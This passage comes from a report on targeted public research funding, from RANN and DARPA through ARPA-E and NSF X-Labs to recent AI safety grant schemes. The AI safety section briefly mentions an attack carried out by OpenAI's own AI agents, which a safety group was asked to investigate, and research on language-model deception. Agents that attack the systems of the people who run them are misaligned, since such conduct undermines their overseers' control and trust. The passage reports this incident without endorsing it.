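RANN had identified problems to work on but had done much less planning. A task force had advised NSF to start with perhaps two areas so that it could fund them properly, but NSF started with about six, including energy, natural hazards and a broad category of societal problems. GAO also found that major interest groups and some federal agencies had little or no say in RANN's research on land use and revenue sharing. The "national needs" therefore largely reflected the views of engineers and NSF staff.

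A programme manager assessed each proposal and could ask outside experts for reviews, but relied heavily on personal judgement. The manager considered scientific merit, relevance and the expected usefulness of the results, among other things. More senior officials then reviewed the manager's recommendation.

RANN commissioned very little research. Between 1971 and 1974, 93 percent of its 1,829 awards went to unsolicited proposals. Staff generally judged these one at a time, so a manager considering a project on lead pollution, for example, might have no rival design to compare it with. By October 1974 RANN had also issued 14 solicitations, which set narrower objectives and made proposals compete directly. It advertised one to about 20,000 recipients.

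In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences called RANN's social science "not impressive" and blamed its "top down character". That criticism appears to conflict with GAO's 93 percent figure, but both may be right, because RANN's staff chose the subjects and the winning proposals without dictating most of the experiments.

Political decisions changed RANN's priorities faster than researchers could adapt. After the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, the White House raised NSF's 1975 request for RANN from $82.0 million to $151.6 million, with nearly all of the increase going to energy. Congress then capped spending on RANN's other work, and research on the environmental effects of energy got $1.2 million instead of the $8.0 million NSF had requested. A new federal energy agency also took charge of $51.4 million of solar and geothermal research.

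That transfer was arguably RANN's biggest success. The solar programme, which included work on heating for buildings, photovoltaic cells and wind power (*Solar energy*), became the basis for renewable energy research at the Department of Energy. Other agencies took over work on fires and on the Chesapeake Bay. RANN also devised the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which still funds research by small firms. Some of RANN's longer-lasting effects would not have been predicted from a list of national problems. Abbate argues that the period's acceptance of applied science helped engineers and computer scientists gain a permanent place at NSF.

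RANN ended in 1977. A new NSF director, Richard Atkinson, set up a task force, which concluded that the programme distracted NSF from supporting undirected university research. Green and Lepkowski report that RANN's supporters thought the task force was rigged. NSF said publicly that RANN's replacement would mount a "more sharply focused" attack on national problems (IEEE Spectrum's *News from Washington*, 1977).

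NSF's own histories treat RANN as a mistake, while Green and Lepkowski regard it as a good idea that academic scientists never accepted. Abbate also emphasizes that opposition most, but she describes real failings too. NSF lacked the skills to manage large applied projects, even after hiring people from NASA, and many academics had little experience of getting results to users. Some of the research addressed poverty and racism, which had no technological fix. Opposition from academic scientists can explain why RANN closed so soon, but not why GAO found too little contact with the people meant to use its results.

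### Rothschild's customers and contractors

In 1971 Lord Rothschild, who ran the British government's central policy staff, proposed involving users in a different way, by giving them the money. The customer would say what it wanted, the contractor would do it if possible, and the customer would pay (The Spectator, 1971). The customers were government departments, and the research councils were among the contractors. According to *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D* (Parker, 2016), Rothschild wanted to move the councils' money for applied research to the departments, and each department would have a chief scientist to act as the customer on its behalf.

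The councils objected fiercely. One MP asked how many of the Medical Research Council's 76 units and 30 research groups would close, and what would happen to the 1,248 individual grants it gave each year (Hansard, 1971). In the House of Lords, a peer who liked the principle doubted that anyone could fix the percentage of each council's work that it should cover (Hansard, *Government research and development*). The doubt was reasonable, because a study of how arteries harden might be basic biology to the scientist doing it and applied research to a health minister, and under Rothschild's scheme that classification determined who controlled the money.

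The government adopted a slightly weaker version (The Spectator, 1973). Under a 1973 agreement, some of the Medical Research Council's funds moved to the health department, and new committees brought policymakers and researchers together (*Who needs what from a national health research system*). The department now had a say in which research was relevant, but it still needed the council's scientists to tell it what was feasible.

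On 1 April 1981 the health departments returned all of the transferred money to the council. *Rothschild reversed* (Davies, 2018) stresses how unusual this was. Less than a year earlier, a review had recommended keeping the system, with no exception for medicine. No other council got its transferred money back in this way.

A general retreat from Rothschild's principle therefore can't explain the return. Medicine may have been a poor fit for the principle, because a health department can say that it wants fewer strokes but can't easily specify the laboratory work that would prevent them. If so, the lesson for a new funder is that departments should commission only work they can describe, such as a trial of two existing treatments. But the Medical Research Council may also have been better than other councils at getting its way, in which case the principle may have been workable in medicine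 too.

Agricultural research, where the transfers stayed in place, also had a difficult decade. In 1981 the Agricultural Research Council decided to cut its animal breeding institute heavily, mainly to free up money for new priorities such as plant nutrition. The arrangements that followed Rothschild's reforms had also proved unstable. The decision came some months before Margaret Thatcher's government made serious cuts to the council's budget. According to Soft Machines, her government later moved billions of pounds from applied to curiosity-driven research, largely under the influence of one adviser, George Guise. Customers with large research budgets at the start of the 1970s could not count on keeping them.

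Rothschild's most lasting contribution to health may have been to give the English health department a research budget and some practice in deciding what it wanted to know. It's much harder to say whether patients benefited, since the department often paid for research by scientists whom the council would have supported anyway.

### What targeting needs

Three programmes are too few to establish general rules, especially as none had a comparison group. But their successes and failures have some features in common.

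Targeting worked best when the funder could specify what it needed next. NCI ordered clean cell lines and standard viruses and got them, but it could not order a vaccine against a human cancer virus that nobody had found. RANN did better with solar heating and fire safety, where engineers had something definite to build or test, than with poverty. When the goal is clear but the next research step is not, a targeted call is safer than a contract because applicants can suggest their own approaches.

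A funder also needs enough researchers who can do the work. The early virus programme could draw on scientists who had worked on polio, for whom cancer viruses were probably a fairly small change of subject. RANN asked academics used to working independently to coordinate large projects, and many wouldn't or couldn't. If nobody works close to the subject, Myers's estimates suggest that a call of ordinary size will attract few people from more distant fields. The funder may then do better to spend its first few years training researchers and helping others switch fields.

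The buyer also needs expertise. Rothschild's chief scientists were supposed to provide it, and RANN's managers were well qualified, but the virus programme shows the risk of getting it from the people being paid to do the research. In a small field, nearly everyone who understands the work may want a contract. A funder can bring in reviewers from neighbouring fields, as Zinder's committee suggested, though they will know less about the details.

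Finally, funding for a subject has to last longer than one grant. Myers's winners moved away from the subject after four to five years, and RANN closed after six. RANN's solar research survived because another agency was ready to pay for it, so a funder that expects to lose interest in a subject should find another funder to take over early. But lasting funding can weaken competition, as it did in the virus programme, where steady growth had made renewal nearly automatic. Zinder's committee proposed keeping the money in the subject while giving contractors three years' notice that they would have to compete for it again.

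## Programme managers and grants to whole organisations

RANN's managers used their own judgement to choose proposals, but mostly from those researchers sent them. A programme manager in the full sense starts with a technical goal, picks teams to pursue it, and stops or expands their projects along the way. A government can also do nearly the reverse and fund a scientist or laboratory for years while asking for little in return. Neither method relies on a panel to rank projects, so each needs another way to catch bad choices.

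### How DARPA and ARIA run a programme

The best-known example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US government set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. A typical DARPA programme runs as follows.

1. DARPA hires a scientist or engineer as a manager, usually for three to five years. Many come from universities or companies and later go back.
2. The manager looks for a military capability that nobody has yet and a technical reason to think it has become possible. DARPA's leaders then question the idea. They use a list that George Heilmeier, the director in the mid-1970s, made standard, which includes how people do the job today, who would care if the new method worked, and how to test progress midway and at the end.
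3. The manager publishes a call with technical targets and picks the teams. Managers may ask outside experts for advice but don't have to follow it, as Goldstein and Kearney (2024) explain in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*.
4. The manager often backs several teams with competing methods and checks their results against the targets at the end of each phase. A team that falls short can lose its funding.
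5. If the technology works, the manager tries to persuade one of the armed services or a company to adopt it.

A DARPA programme manager takes the national aim into account when choosing the target, before anyone writes a proposal. The manager then only has to ask whether each project would help reach that target, whereas an NSF reviewer has to ask whether each project might benefit society. A DARPA programme is also close to a plan in the sense used here, since it has a stated result and ordered steps.

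Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) copied much of this. Parliament created it in 2022, and it opened in January 2023 with £800 million. Its managers, called programme directors, also serve for a few years. Each first describes a broad area that looks important and neglected, then publishes a narrower thesis about what research could achieve there and invites criticism. ARIA then invites teams to apply for funding, often totalling tens of millions of pounds. One early programme, Safeguarded AI, is about AI safety.

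DARPA serves the military, but the government named no field for ARIA. The Act that created ARIA lets ministers give it directions only on grounds of national security. Its programme directors therefore decide which problems matter to the country, and then direct the research quite closely. The Act also left ARIA outside Britain's freedom of information law, which makes its choices harder for outsiders to examine.

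### When managers overrule the reviewers

Nobody can say what a peer-review panel would have funded with the money DARPA spent on the internet and satellite navigation, which its supporters often cite. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an American agency modelled on DARPA that made its first awards in 2009, allows a better comparison. Outside experts score every full proposal, and a manager can then disregard the scores.

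In 2010, for example, ARPA-E opened a programme to develop battery systems for electric cars that cost $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. Applicants first sent short concept papers. A former staff member recalls in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Attacks on ARPA-E Endanger US Energy Innovation* that managers kept papers that at least one reader was extremely enthusiastic about, and later defended their choices to the agency's leaders. Reviewers then scored the full proposals from 1 to 5, applicants replied to the criticisms, and the manager recommended winners to ARPA-E's director, who nearly always agreed.

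Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31 percent. For each programme, they calculated what the cut-off would have been if the agency had picked the same number of proposals strictly by average score. The battery programme, for example, selected 9 of 74 proposals, so its cut-off was the ninth-highest score. Of 165 finished projects, which had cost $393 million, 55 percent had scored below their programme's cut-off. If managers had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69 percent.

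So the managers did use the scores, but loosely. One more point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, whereas strict ranking would have raised it by 47.

ARPA-E's programme managers particularly favoured proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. Goldstein and Kearney found that a high top score improved a proposal's chances even after they allowed for the median score, while one very low score did little harm. An ARPA-E manager might well have chosen proposal C in the earlier example, which lost because of one low score. Managers also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score. This result is only suggestive, because "creative" was one of 15 words the study tested and appeared in only 2 percent of reviews.

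Managers also had information that reviewers lacked. The typical reviewer in the data read six proposals and couldn't know what else the programme would fund. A manager who already had three projects on new electrode materials could pass over a fourth, however well it scored, and fund one on a battery that didn't use lithium. This is a good reason to let managers depart from the ranking even if they are no better than reviewers at judging a single proposal.

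The results of projects that managers picked despite a low average score are harder to interpret. By the end of 2015, 45 percent of all finished projects had produced a publication and 42 percent a patent application. By early 2016, 32 percent had reached some commercial or similar step, such as private investment or a new company. The low-scoring projects did about as well on each measure, and Goldstein and Kearney conclude that ARPA-E got more uncertain and creative work without giving up short-term output.

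That conclusion is a bit stronger than the data allow. With only 165 projects, the estimates are rough. Low-scoring projects were about 5 percentage points less likely to publish, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Only two of the 15 comparisons showed differences that stood out, and both went against projects with a low minimum score. Those projects were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any output. These differences could be due to chance, or the harsh reviewer may sometimes have been right.

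Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected would have done, because ARPA-E didn't fund them. ARPA-E's purpose was to change the American energy system. That takes decades, and a count of patents doesn't measure it. The paper discloses that Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

### Changing projects midway

Programme managers' work continues after they choose the teams. According to *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020), an earlier study by Goldstein and Kearney, ARPA-E's staff could abandon a project, shrink it, or expand its budget or timetable. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can end a failing project quickly.

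The average budget of the 165 finished projects grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million, and the average schedule grew from 2.2 years to 2.7, so managers added more time and money than they took away. They may have been rewarding success, or they may have found it hard to refuse teams they had picked themselves. The averages fit either explanation, and they don't show the cuts that managers made to some projects.

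The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, thought the autonomy of ARPA-E's programme managers helped create the conditions for success. But they warned that autonomy did not ensure success and that its absence would not guarantee failure (*An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017).

### Paying the scientist instead of the project

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American medical charity, picks biologists it thinks exceptional, pays them for years at their own universities and lets them change subject when they like. In the 1990s its appointments lasted five years and were renewable. An ordinary NIH grant pays for a specified project, and a scientist whose project fails will find it hard to renew the grant.

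*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who mostly relied on NIH grants. The Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group would suggest, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

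The institute looks for scientists who are about to do something remarkable, so those it chooses would probably have outperformed their peers without its support. To reduce this selection bias, the three economists drew their comparison group from winners of prestigious early-career prizes, and gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the Hughes scientists' before appointment. This adjusts for differences that appear on a CV, but the institute's judges may also have been swayed by an unpublished result or an unusually bold plan, which the economists couldn't observe.

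The increase in flops is only weak evidence that freedom, rather than talent, explains the Hughes scientists' results. A group that was simply more talented should have fewer flops, but total output rose by 39 percent, so flops hardly changed as a share of all papers. The share of papers that became major hits rose by about 40 percent, which is more impressive but harder to separate from talent. Hughes scientists also usually had more money, so some of the gain may have come from larger laboratories rather than freedom.

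The study is still decent evidence that very good scientists do at least as well with long-term, flexible funding as with project grants. It provides little evidence about average scientists. It also measured citations, while a government with a national aim would want to know whether the work helped patients. A funder that lets scientists change subject can steer them only by choosing whom to appoint, and some of them will stop working on the problem it wants solved.

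### X-Labs

The National Science Foundation is now trying something similar with whole organisations. It announced the programme as Tech Labs in December 2025, with awards of $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years, as AIP reported. In May 2026 it relaunched it as X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years. In July, the White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) backed the approach, calling for money to go to individual scientists and new research organisations ahead of "legacy institutions".

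NSF names a broad topic, and each team proposes its own mission within it. NSF's (2026) slides for a June webinar set out three phases.

| Phase | Money for each team | Length | How a team enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (planning) | Up to $1.5 million in total | 9 months | An eight-page proposal, then a presentation to a review panel |
| 1 | $10 million to $50 million a year | 24 to 36 months | NSF judges its progress in Phase 0 |
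| 2 | $10 million to $50 million a year | 24 to 36 months | NSF decides again whether to continue |

A team that completed both main phases would receive between $40 million and $300 million, so the full $1.5 billion would pay for between 5 and 37 such teams. *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress think tank, had called for 25 labs with seven years of funding each, which would cost at least $1.75 billion.

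An X-Lab must control its own spending, research direction, hiring and intellectual property, and its senior staff must work for it full time by Phase 1. However, NSF pays only after a team shows that it has met an agreed milestone. X-Labs therefore have a lot of freedom in how they work but less security than a Hughes scientist. They are closer to a DARPA programme in which the team writes its own goal. Adam Russell, the official who runs them, used to work at DARPA (Ruiz 2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*).

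By early December 2026 NSF had published calls on all five of its topics for the year, including quantum systems, scientific instruments and AI for physical systems. It had not listed any winning teams on its programme page, although it had planned for the first quantum teams to start that month. In July 2027 it should begin deciding which of those teams enter Phase 1, so there are no results to judge yet.

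### The argument over X-Labs

Pierre Azoulay, the economist who led the Hughes study, responded to X-Labs with an essay in *Science*. *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, a July reply from the Federation of American Scientists, describes him as sceptical that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs.

The reply argues that donors have already tested the idea and that government often takes over what donors have shown to work. In 2003 the philanthropist Paul Allen gave $100 million for an institute whose first project was an atlas of gene activity in the mouse brain, and later federal brain research built on it. More recently, the non-profit Convergent Research has launched ten "focused research organizations", small teams that pursue one goal for a limited time. The reply credits such groups with, among other things, a 27-fold cut in the cost of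 studying proteins on a large scale.

These are real achievements, but the reply's author helped promote focused research organisations from the start and chose which successes to cite. A list of what all ten organisations set out to do, and how many succeeded, would be more persuasive. Private success also doesn't show that a government can do the same. The Hughes institute has an endowment, so it can maintain its support for as long as it likes. NSF is promising ten years of support out of annual budgets, and it has neither a permanent director nor a board.

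The reply's better argument is that X-Labs are small. They average $150 million a year, about 2 percent of NSF's budget, and the money comes from the directorate that runs them. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called the programme a "terrible idea" because he thinks the administration is sacrificing basic research to pay for it. Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* reports fears of cuts of up to 30 percent to existing directorates. Cuts that large would free far more money than X-Labs need, so X-Labs alone can't explain them. But ITIF's *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026) reports that the president has asked Congress to cut NSF to $3.9 billion for 2027. If Congress agreed, X-Labs would take nearly 4 percent of NSF's budget, which would make Lane's complaint look stronger.

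### What protects the money without a ranking

Peer review makes it hard for one person to waste a lot of money on a bad idea or a friend. Funders that give up peer review rely instead on some mix of short appointments, a customer, milestones and later evaluation.

Short appointments limit how long a bad judgement can last. A manager who leaves after three years can't renew the same teams for a decade, and has little career reason to avoid risk. The former ARPA-E staff member wrote that managers have "no time for building empires". The Special Virus Cancer Program renewed contracts almost automatically and had no comparable limit on its contractors. But managers on short appointments leave before they learn whether they chose well, and their successors may not care about the projects they inherit.

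A customer can tell a funder early on if nobody will use the result. DARPA works for armed services that can test a device and buy it, while ARPA-E depends on companies wanting what it funds. RANN mostly lacked a customer, and its work lasted best where another agency was ready to take it over, as with solar energy.

Milestones work when a team can say in advance what success would look like, such as a battery system that costs $250 per kilowatt-hour. They are a less definite safeguard for X-Labs, because teams can renegotiate them and NSF intends to reward major progress even when a team misses some. This flexibility is sensible for uncertain research, but it leaves NSF's staff to decide case by case who has earned the money. NSF had not yet written the criteria for entering Phase 1 when it held its last webinar before the July deadline for quantum proposals, according to R&D World's *NSF's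 $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*. Unless NSF publishes clear criteria before it chooses, rejected teams and taxpayers will have trouble showing unfair treatment or favouritism.

Later evaluation is the slowest protection, and politicians may not wait for it. The president's 2027 budget would cut ARPA-E by 43 percent, long before anyone can say whether its early projects changed the energy system. Evaluation also depends on good records. Goldstein and Kearney could check the decisions of ARPA-E's managers only because the agency had collected reviewers' scores, even though it didn't have to follow them. A funder that lets managers overrule reviewers should keep the scores, and could fund a few of the proposals its managers turned down to see how those projects perform.

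## Public funding of AI safety research to date

Public grant schemes for AI safety research are recent and mostly small. Five of the six below are targeted calls, and the sixth has a programme manager.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs three of the public programmes that fund AI safety research. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity that Canadian governments help to fund.

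| Scheme | Sponsor | Money | Who set the subjects | Who judged | Grant size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | AISI, with other governments, companies and charities | £27 million | AISI | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | £50,000 to £1 million | At most 7.5% |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with two private funders | $10.9 million in first awards | NSF and its partners | Expert reviewers advised and NSF officials decided | Up to $1.5 million | Not known |
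| AI safety Catalyst grants | Canadian government, through CIFAR | About C$1 million in each of two rounds | CIFAR | In the second round, a research council and outside experts | C$100,000, then up to C$140,000 | Not known |
| Systemic Safety Grants | AISI, with two parts of UKRI | £4 million in the first phase | AISI | AISI and its partners | Up to £200,000 | Not known |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | £5 million | AISI | AISI | £50,000 to £200,000 | Not known |
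| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million | A programme director | ARIA | £2 million to £3.5 million in a 2026 call | Not known |

### How the Alignment Project chose

AISI opened the Alignment Project, a funding competition, in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. AISI was then part of the British science ministry, so it was closer to ministers than UKRI is. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Researchers at universities, companies and non-profits in any country could apply under any priority area. AISI therefore stated its priorities without planning the order in which the research had to be done.

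Applicants began with a short expression of interest. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the team would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for this stage.

- Relevance. The proposal defines its problem clearly and serves the project's objectives, preferably in a priority area.
- Feasibility. The methods, timetable and budget are realistic.
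- Innovation. The work is original and goes beyond small improvements on existing research.
- Actionability. The project will produce something definite, and the applicants explain how it will reach the people who could use it.
- Team and resources. The applicants have the skills and record to do the work, and the budget is reasonable.

Only two of the criteria, relevance and actionability, address the national aim. They are more specific than NSF's broader impacts criterion because AISI had already chosen the subject. The guidance does not weight the criteria, so a very original idea could presumably make up for doubts about whether the research would be used.

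More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 12.6 percent of applicants therefore passed the first stage, and 59 percent of the shortlist then won a grant. The overall success rate was at most 7.5 percent. (AISI gives only a minimum for the number of applications, so the true rates may be a little lower.)

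About 94 percent of the rejections came at the first stage, when assessors had the least to read. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage, or more than 100 proposals a day, though AISI may have taken longer. The NIH evidence suggests that reviewers can remove weak proposals but are much less reliable at ranking the rest, and cutting 800 proposals to 101 requires a lot of ranking. Some of the 700 that AISI turned away were probably as good as some of the 60 it funded.

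Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to work with a "Research Sponsor", an expert who helped improve the research plan, the budget and the explanation of how the work would make AI safer. This probably helped people from other fields, and AISI had said it wanted applicants who were just starting to explore the subject. But a sponsor may also steer proposals towards ideas AISI already likes, which would narrow the range of approaches AISI was trying to widen. AISI's rules kept sponsors off the final panel. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

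### Company money and a small field

The rules also let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI systems, was in the coalition from the start, so it could have influenced who studies such systems. AISI didn't say in its announcement of the awards whether any company used this right.

OpenAI joined in February 2026 with £5.6 million. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said its money would not influence selection and would only let AISI support more of the projects it had vetted. That is plausible for the first round, because AISI had planned to finish choosing projects in November 2025. The promise would matter more in a second round, because the rules would let OpenAI score applications from the start.

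One of the experts may also have a conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants, and he sits on the project's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The board may have played no part in choosing grants, and AISI may have kept Bengio away from any decision about LawZero, but AISI didn't explain in its announcement how it handled this. Bengio had also won one of CIFAR's first grants. This problem arises in small fields, and it was far worse in the Special Virus Cancer Program.

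### What the Alignment Project funded, and the second round

DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that teams in eight countries won grants, down from 42 countries. The drop may only reflect where the strongest research groups are.

AISI described three of the projects in detail. LawZero is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI, including to the question of what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an AI training method that Silverstein helped invent and that should give more predictable results than the usual methods.

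Myers estimated that scientists would need to expect about $4 million to change 30 percent of their research. AISI's largest grants were about a third of that, yet hundreds of institutions applied. One likely reason is that many applicants didn't have to change their research much. Bergemann and Morris could apply economic tools they already had to a new problem, and many computer scientists were presumably already working on something close to alignment.

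AISI pays its grantees monthly in arrears, and only after they report on their milestones. At the end of the grant, it checks whether they have achieved the agreed outcomes. This gives AISI more control than NSF has over a standard grant, but it may be awkward for a small non-profit, which has to cover a month's salaries before AISI pays.

In February 2026, AISI said £27 million was available for alignment research. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* reported awards of more than £27 million to more than 60 projects. If AISI committed the whole sum, the average grant was about £450,000.

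AISI and DSIT had both said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but it didn't. According to the same August page, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The page gives no reason. An economist who had spent the spring preparing a proposal would have been unable to submit it, and may be slower to respond next time.

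In October the UK government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will cover testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). It is unclear how much, if any, will go to outside researchers.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

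NSF had started earlier, with a scheme much closer to its ordinary competitions. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals on making machine-learning systems safe enough for settings such as hospitals and self-driving vehicles. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave NSF $5 million for the programme. If the planned total included that gift, private money would have covered a quarter of it.

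NSF used its eligibility rules to limit the funding to safety research. Each proposal had to explain in plain language what safety would mean for the system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and describe how the team would test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they left out any required section. It also excluded work that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate, and work on defending systems against attackers.

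Reviewers applied NSF's two usual criteria and four more about the safety plan. Open Philanthropy and its partner, Good Ventures, could observe the process and read anonymized reviews, but NSF made the decisions. Employees of the two organizations couldn't take part in any proposal. This arrangement separates private funders from decisions more clearly than the Alignment Project's does, and the private funders still contributed.

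NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, or just under $1 million each. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for keeping automated systems within safe limits. At the University of Virginia, for example, researchers planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic situations that might make it fail. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one shared between UCLA and the University of Illinois, were plainly about generative AI such as ChatGPT.

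These projects fit the call, whose examples included autonomous vehicles and healthcare. But a government mainly worried about losing control of very capable AI systems would have got much less than $10.9 million worth of relevant research. Engineers who build aircraft and robots already used the word "safety" in their own work, so a call that used it broadly was likely to attract them. AISI's two questions are narrower, so its 60 projects are probably more concentrated on loss of control.

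NSF had planned another $10 million for a second year, with proposals due in January 2024. It has since archived the call.

### Canada's small grants

Canada's scheme covers an even wider range of subjects with much less money. The federal government pays for it, and CIFAR runs it independently as the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In the first round, ten projects each received C$100,000 for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). One is designing safeguards for automated chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Another is building a tool to detect foreign interference in politics.

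For the second round, CIFAR required a researcher in the social sciences or humanities to lead each project, and offered to help these leaders find technical partners. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* also gives its criteria fixed weights, which NSF doesn't do.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential impact on society | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
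| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

If one proposal scores a point higher than another on impact but a point lower on both originality and the applicants' excellence, it gains 0.35 points and loses 0.40, so the two finish almost level. Impact can therefore decide who wins, but because it has the largest weight, errors in judging it also have the largest effect.

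CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight, at a total cost of more than C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). One project will test whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' attitudes more than a single conversation does. That study would probably have fallen outside AISI's two questions, although a democratic government has obvious reasons to want the answer.

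### Britain's other schemes

The Systemic Safety Grants were AISI's first grant scheme. They cover the effects on society when organisations rely on AI, including deepfakes and failures in healthcare or energy supply. British organisations could apply for up to £200,000, alone or with foreign partners. The government set aside £8.5 million and planned to spend £4 million of it on about 20 projects in a first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI chose 20 projects, which it announced in *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

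The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants for universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. Its £5 million would pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum. AISI asks applicants for research that would not happen without the money (*Grants*). But hardly any applicants will admit that they would do the work anyway, and AISI would find it difficult to check.

The Challenge Fund drew more than 100 applications in its first three months, and AISI then changed some of the rules in response to complaints. It had planned to pay grantees only when they finished, which small organisations could rarely afford, so it switched to monthly payments. It also issued clearer guidance on costs.

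Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme, is the largest of the six schemes and the most closely directed. Its goal is to show that groups of AI agents can help people model and verify critical systems. Verification means proving mathematically that a system will behave as its specification requires, which is a stronger guarantee than passing many tests. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams with expertise in verification and in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics.

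ARIA has since updated the programme's thesis and now aims to test whether AI can make this kind of proof practical for cyber defence at scale. A 2026 call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to teams that would build verified systems and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. A single award could cost several times as much as the whole first phase of the Canadian scheme. The programme is much more coordinated than the Alignment Project, but it depends far more heavily on one approach being right.

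### How private money compares

The largest recent grant for AI safety research came from a private funder, Coefficient Giving. The recipient, Resolution, is a new non-profit that works on rigorous theories and experiments in alignment. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

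OpenAI's gift of £5.6 million was worth $7.5 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million, a third of Resolution's guaranteed funding. The six public schemes in the table total roughly $140 million, which is more than Resolution's guaranteed funding but less than its full grant. That total covers several years and includes private contributions to two of the schemes.

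Other safety organisations have received private grants on this scale. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI asked to investigate an attack by its own AI agents, is funded by a $36 million grant. FAR.AI, another non-profit, secured commitments of over $30 million from several funders in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

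The gap between public and private funders is much smaller for ordinary research grants. Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation, offered between $300,000 and $1 million for research on detecting and correcting deception in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. AISI's range is similar. Private funders, unlike these public calls, have given a single organisation enough money to hire a large staff.

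Coefficient also moved quickly. Resolution says Coefficient confirmed its grant six weeks after their first conversation. AISI planned to take eight to ten weeks from the application deadline, which is fast for a government, and NSF tries to decide within six months. But AISI was choosing among hundreds of applicants for grants of up to £1 million, while Coefficient committed more than a hundred times that amount in a single grant.

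AI companies also fund their own safety research. OpenAI argues that developers are especially well placed to do work that needs advanced models and a lot of computing. The companies' spending may be larger than all the grants above, but outsiders can't easily measure it, partly because research that makes a model safer often makes it a better product. Some also contribute resources instead of cash. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in computing, model access and support for a new British laboratory that will use AI against biological threats.

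Private funding may grow a great deal. Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, though this depends on OpenAI and Anthropic listing on the stock market. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies. Public money could avoid some of that dependence, but the Alignment Project is only partly independent because it takes money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

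### Results so far

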